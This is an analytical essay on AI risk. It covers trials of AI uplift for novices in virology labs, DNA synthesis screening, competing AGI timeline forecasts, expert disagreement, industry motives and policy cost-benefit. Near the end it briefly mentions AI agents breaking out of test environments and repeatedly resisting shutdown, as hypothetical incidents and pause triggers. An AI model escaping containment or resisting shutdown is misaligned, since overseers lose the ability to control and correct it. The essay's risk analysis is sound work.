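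Attackers and defenders can use the same tools without being evenly matched. Defenders have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it while the disease spreads. But they can also work openly, prepare before an attack, and draw on far more money and staff. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for instance, will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The Persuasion writer makes a good argument against banning the tools outright, but does not show that vaccines would arrive in time.

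### Whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

The more immediate fear is that a chatbot could guide an unskilled person through work that once required an expert. AI already does well on tests of such expertise. Chan and colleagues describe a virology troubleshooting test on which the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. They also report that novices who used language models on computer-based biology tasks were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), was small, with ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with a scientific or technical background and programming experience.

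Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the largest randomised trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, the trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models. They had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five separate tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

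In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (four of 77) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five of 76) in the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate decrease in the chance of success to a large increase.

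A modest benefit at each step could still compound. If a project had five independent steps and a novice had a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five would be about 3%. If AI multiplied the success rate at each step by 1.4, to 70%, the chance would be about 17%. But this applies only if AI helps with every step, and a single step that stayed nearly impossible would keep the overall chance close to zero.

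The trial may understate what a persistent person could do with a current model. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It used models from mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask for help. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a single project. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, complete the whole project in secret, and then turn the result into a weapon.

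The outcome surprised experts and superforecasters, who had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Forecasters had underestimated AI at the mathematics olympiad, but this time they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. One of the trial's authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk because of the trial. The author also cautioned that the trial covered only novices. It could not show whether AI would help a team of experts design something new, which might be the greater danger.

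A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks casts some doubt on the conclusion many readers drew from the trial, that hands-on skill is what protects the public. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 finished the task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The models in the trial had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

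This weakens the reassuring interpretation but does not reverse it, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The others might not have done as well even with perfect advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy. But the trial shows that novices find such skills harder to acquire than experts had assumed. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be the best way to find out how much of the remaining difficulty is practical.

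So far the danger also depends on human intentions. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. Guerra emphasises that information is one small step in a long process, and RAND proposes safeguards at every stage: limits on access to risky information, checks on who can buy genetic material, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response that can also identify the attacker.

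Controlling DNA purchases is the closest equivalent to controlling uranium, because a design on a computer has to become a physical molecule before it can infect anyone. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point. But many companies now sell made-to-order DNA, and some laboratories have machines that make it. Screening has also relied heavily on similarity to known dangerous sequences, so AI that designs unfamiliar ones could make screening less reliable. Governments can strengthen controls on DNA, but they are unlikely to make it as scarce as plutonium.

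## Forecasts for the next ten years and how far to trust them

Comparisons with older technologies can suggest how people might cope with a dangerous AI, but not how soon they will have to. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others expect nothing comparable before the middle of the century. These forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree about the same events and partly because they are predicting different ones.

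### Forecasts of gradual change

Rodney Brooks's dated predictions of 2018 mostly held up, and his *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* adds five that run until 1 January 2036. He expects the hands of humanoid robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. He expects language models to need a lot of other software to keep them within limits, and researchers to have several candidates to succeed today's neural networks but no clear winner. He also predicts that quantum computers will be useful mainly for physics and materials, and that the future of self-driving cars in America depends on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and above all on how often people have to intervene.

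None of the five forecasts is about whether AI will surpass people at mental work, and Brooks notes that they imply nothing about what happens after 2036. They could all come true even if an AI could reason better than every living scientist, as long as it could not do manual tasks such as buttoning a shirt.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, which presumably means after 2036, though they give no date. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that even the social effects of existing AI three to five years later were "anyone's guess". They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They call the core of their thesis, that benefits and risks come from deploying AI, a very weak claim. A person could accept it and still expect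 companies to deploy extremely powerful AI within five years, so the prediction of slow change depends on their additional claims about speed limits.

Elon University, which ran the 2014 canvassing with Pew, has since asked experts how AI will have changed "being human" by 2035. The answers in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* are essays, and most give no thresholds or probabilities. Vint Cerf, who was optimistic about jobs in 2014, expects that people and other AI systems will routinely use imperfect AI and rely on it too much, and that failures will spread from one system to the next. Marjory Blumenthal of RAND thinks that technological change usually happens more slowly than people expect, and that work with a lot of human contact, such as nursing and teaching, will change less than other work.

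Other contributors are much bolder. Stephen Downes expects that by 2035 people will have to accept that they are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth. The futurist Jerome Glenn warns that superintelligence could emerge from the interaction of many AGIs if governments do not license them first. The respondents in 2014 mostly argued about how far AI would spread and what it would do to jobs, while these contributors, looking ahead to 2035, take everyday use for granted and disagree about superhuman intelligence.

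### Forecasts of human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

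The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because these dates assume agreement before 2100, they make AGI look closer than the experts think it is. Combining the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

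The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives much earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

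Even some people who share their worries think this is too fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that others are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of researchers. In late 2023, the 2,778 researchers it surveyed gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116.

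| Source | What has to happen | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 | No large deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No large deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at a limited cost | 25% by 2039, median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
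| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 | No major disruption to science |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy and society | Decades | None, even if AI methods advance very fast |
| Brooks | Humanoid robots' hands stay far worse than people's | Until at least 2036 | None |

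### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The AI Impacts survey is the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. Its dates for when machines could do every task better than people and when they could do every occupation better are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. Many respondents probably read "occupation" and pictured perhaps a surgeon or a priest rather than a list of tasks, so their answers are not very strong evidence for either date.

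Metaculus also has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and general AI. The weaker standard consists mostly of tests a computer can take, while the stronger one includes assembling a model car from its parts. Someone who expects fast progress in reasoning and slow progress in robotics could reasonably give dates many years apart for the two.

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that their second milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will be reached before 2028. The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though its definition of AGI demands no more ability than that milestone. The definition also requires a limited price, commercial release and the agreement of most panellists, but these conditions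 might add only a few years. Some of the disagreement may reflect timing, because the experts answered six months before the evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues.

The condition about a slowdown also makes the forecasts harder to compare. In a later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting a release would not necessarily slow research inside the company. But if governments or companies did slow research and AI did not take over in 2027, Lifland and colleagues might still have been right about what the technology could do.

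### How reliable the forecasters are

Both groups have recently underestimated AI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

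In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expected dates had hardly changed. METR then published its study of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI assistance was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

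Large revisions make sense when the evidence is surprising, but this one depends heavily on a single report. METR stressed that its estimate of AI's share was very uncertain. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, and published more of the underlying data than Anthropic had allowed.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's result into a date. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use recent data from the same few companies and most of the extrapolations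 continue a recent trend. The filtered model is also uncertain because a result to which the model gave less than a 4% chance may be a rare event that it describes correctly or a sign that it is wrong. The researchers considered possible faults and reached no firm conclusion, so the February date deserves less trust than the general claim that progress has been faster than they expected.

Near-term accuracy has so far been little help in choosing between long-term views. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether AI will be able to run a laboratory in 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey of more than 400 forecasters about AI's progress in 2025. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Those who expected it by then and those who expected it later did about equally well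 on the 2025 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a similar result for a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that came due by mid-2025.

### The argument that changes this large are rare

Very large and fast changes rarely happen, so a prediction of one needs unusually strong evidence. Williams, who is sympathetic to this argument, applies it to three predictions: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. If all three came true, the result would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history.

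A rough calculation shows how much evidence the argument requires. Suppose the only comparable transformations were the beginnings of agriculture and industry, two in about 10,000 years. The chance that one begins in any given decade would then be about 0.2%. Evidence that is ten times as likely when a transformation is coming as when one isn't would raise this chance to about 2%, and evidence a hundred times as likely would raise it to about 17%.

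The argument's weak point is its choice of comparison. Almost all of those 10,000 years passed without computers, which can now prove theorems, so they may be a poor guide to the 2030s. A sceptic could instead count past predictions that human-level AI was about twenty years away, such as Herbert Simon's, which have all failed so far. Someone who expects rapid change could count the AI milestones that arrived earlier than experts expected. Each comparison gives a different starting probability, and none is obviously the right one. The argument is a good reason not to accept predictions about 2027 on the basis of one graph, but it doesn't justify ignoring further evidence.

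Williams also thinks the argument counts only against the speed and scale of these changes, not their direction. Self-improvement may be slower than its believers expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. That matters a great deal for anyone planning for 2028. But if AI took thirty years rather than three to surpass people at most mental work, a child born in 2026 would still spend most of their life with such AI. Williams adds that he knows of no decisive argument even against the fast version, so sceptics have to accept that it might be true, and public decisions should take that into account.

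The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a way to check whether a very low estimate is sincere. Someone who updates consistently cannot expect their probability to rise on average, because if they did, they should already have raised it. If it is now p, the chance that it will ever reach a higher value q is therefore at most

p / q

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%, and at most a 2% chance of ever raising it to 50%. If someone's estimate has risen from 1% to 10% since 2022, either they have seen evidence that they had at most a 10% chance of seeing, or they were too confident in 2022.

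People can still reasonably expect to become more worried. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that very powerful AI will arrive, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, has an overall estimate of 4%. That estimate should rise to 5% if the AI arrives, which they think is likely, and fall to zero if it never does.

### Why discussion does not settle the matter

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether sceptics and worried experts would converge if they talked for long enough. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought 22 of them together. The worried group, all specialists, gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

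The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. They did not mainly disagree about what AI would do in the next few years, so events in those years could do little to settle the argument. Their differences seemed to come from more general beliefs about how quickly the world changes and who has the burden of proof.

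The two groups were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a major fall in population or well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40%. This fits Williams's view that the strongest disagreement is about speed. But thousand-year forecasts are little more than expressions of attitude, since nobody has a record of making them well. The sample was also small, at 22 people.

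Zvi's simpler explanation, in *The Three AI Pills*, is that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey suggests that this is only part of the explanation. It asked experts how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A different assumption about AI's abilities therefore changed the estimate by a factor of five, whereas the two groups in the earlier study differed by a factor of more than 160. The comparison is loose, because the outcomes and participants were different. Still, people who agree about AI's abilities can clearly disagree about what happens next. For example, some of the 2026 panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective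 laws before anything so deadly could happen, while others did not.

Most experts expect some smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event did happen, the median expert gave even odds that it would come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that year. It would be a serious failure but far from dystopia.

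### Whether the warnings serve the companies that make them

The public argument about extinction intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. In Prospect, Philip Ball objects that journalists treated these claims as authoritative because of who made them. He thinks the industry sets the terms of the debate, and that both its warnings and its boasts promote a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that the news media treat people in the industry as experts and put everyone else in a "sceptics box".

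The vocabulary may have a similar effect. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, recalls that John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from the rival field of cybernetics. Words such as "hallucination" suggest that a program has a mind that has briefly lost touch with reality, but the program produces true and false sentences by the same statistical process. Sinha thinks this language directs public concern towards rogue minds and away from how companies build and use software.

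A motive is a reason to give testimony less weight, but it is not evidence that the testimony is false. If a company has a 90% chance of warning of catastrophe when the danger is real and a 60% chance when it is not, its warning should multiply the odds of danger by only 1.5. If it would issue the warning in either case, the warning should neither raise nor lower the odds. Similarly, a plumber who recommends a new boiler stands to profit from the sale, but the old boiler may still be dangerous, and someone else can inspect it to find out.

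The warnings also may not be good for business. Slow Boring's *It's not “bad marketing” from A.I. companies* argues that telling customers a product may cause extinction or mass unemployment is such poor advertising that the executives probably mean it. OpenAI's founders held these beliefs long before they released GPT-2, an early language model. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but sincere people are often wrong, and their warnings can still help the companies. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its developers free publicity by insisting that AGI was near, and helped persuade the American government that it could not do without those developers.

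Bender's objection about expertise is stronger than the argument from motive. Someone who trains language models knows how fast the models are improving but may not know how a pandemic spreads or how a government responds to an attack. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes this point about insiders who quote probabilities of extinction, and doubts that the numbers have any basis. It also cautions critics against dismissing the warnings as scare tactics, since AI developers plainly are building systems that do things nobody intended. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerated what AI would soon do but finds his account of the two companies plausible.

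Warnings also carry less weight when they come from people who read the same reports and discuss them at the same parties, because their judgments aren't independent. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world dominated by a circle of non-profits that mainly fear existential risks. Ajeya Cotra of METR, for instance, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has said there is a reasonable chance of a disaster with very large numbers of deaths within six months. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to their employees. This doesn't make METR's measurements wrong, but it strengthens the case for outside auditors with a legal right to see the evidence.

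Sceptics have interests as well. May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, suggests that many writers and academics condemn AI partly because it threatens their income and status. AI may make their knowledge less valuable, and there is an eager audience for anyone who says it is useless. Each side could cite the other's motives to dismiss its claims without learning anything about AI, so motives are more useful for deciding which claims to check. A company's claims about its unreleased models and a critic's claims about systems the critic has not used both deserve more suspicion than results that outsiders can reproduce.

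### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that rules built around a "future fantasy" would leave the technology already in use ungoverned. Ball, who quotes him in Prospect, lists present problems such as false information, the use of creative work without permission, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. People have limited attention, so fear of extinction plausibly leaves less for other problems.

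The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

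This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which one fear displaces another in a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about Stilgoe's complaint, which concerns what governments do, because a parliament has less capacity to legislate on two issues at once than a person has to worry about both. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas Sinha describes scares that dominate public debate for weeks, about once a year. Researchers could study the effect on governments more directly by comparing how much time legislators spent on present harms before and after such a scare.

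Some policies can address both concerns. A law requiring companies to report incidents and admit independent auditors could reveal a biased hiring program as well as an agent that breaks out of its test environment. The concerns compete more when a government has to decide what its few technical experts should work on.

### What people with different probabilities can agree on

Many disputes about AI policy turn out to be disputes about whether AI is a normal technology, as Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argues. But people do not need the same probability of catastrophe to support the same policy. A policy is worth its cost if

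p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the policy removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the policy.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. One policy is to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, for example through better computer security and faster vaccine production. It costs 1 unit and removes 10% of the risk. Another is to halt the development of more powerful AI, which gives up 50 units of benefits and removes 80% of the risk. These figures are invented, but the probabilities come from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study and the median expert's answers for slow and rapid progress.

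| Probability of catastrophe | Loss avoided by resilience (cost 1) | Loss avoided by a halt (cost 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| 2% | 2 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 80 |

Resilience is worthwhile for anyone whose probability is above 1%, and a halt for anyone above 6.25%. Someone at 2% and someone at 10% can agree on resilience but not on a halt. The median expert's answers were 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, so even one person might oppose a halt if progress is slow and support it if progress is rapid.

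By this calculation, the sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% would reject both policies. But resilience has benefits even without an AI catastrophe, because it also protects people from ordinary criminals and natural epidemics. It is the easiest policy for the two sides to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it for both catastrophic and more diffuse risks, and think it suits a technology whose effects nobody can predict.

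Two people who agree on the probability of extinction could still disagree about whether a halt is worthwhile. A halt might mean giving up very large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progresses rapidly, experts expect more than a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. But someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might put the loss at 10,000 units or far more. At 10,000 units, a halt is worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability of extinction above about 0.6%. A halt by one company or country might also remove much less than 80% of the risk if its rivals continued, so Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

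Gathering evidence is the other policy with broad support. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 5% learns that research could show whether it is really 10% or zero, and thinks each answer equally likely. Without the research, they would oppose a halt because it would sacrifice 50 units to avoid an expected loss of 40. If the research showed a 10% risk, they would support a halt, for a net gain of 30 units. There is an even chance of that result, so the research is worth up to 15 units to them. Mother Jones reports that a sceptic of the intelligence explosion thought METR's published report was missing too much, and that Cotra, who is far more worried, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence.

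But the research has that value only if its results arrive before the danger does. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 has little time to wait for them, while someone who expects this in 2050 has good reason to wait. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes there will be time beyond 2027, and also if it fails when 2027 passes without a crisis. The two sides could still agree in advance on which results would justify a pause, such as agents repeatedly resisting shutdown outside staged tests. Neither would have to change its forecast first, because each would expect the results to prove it right.
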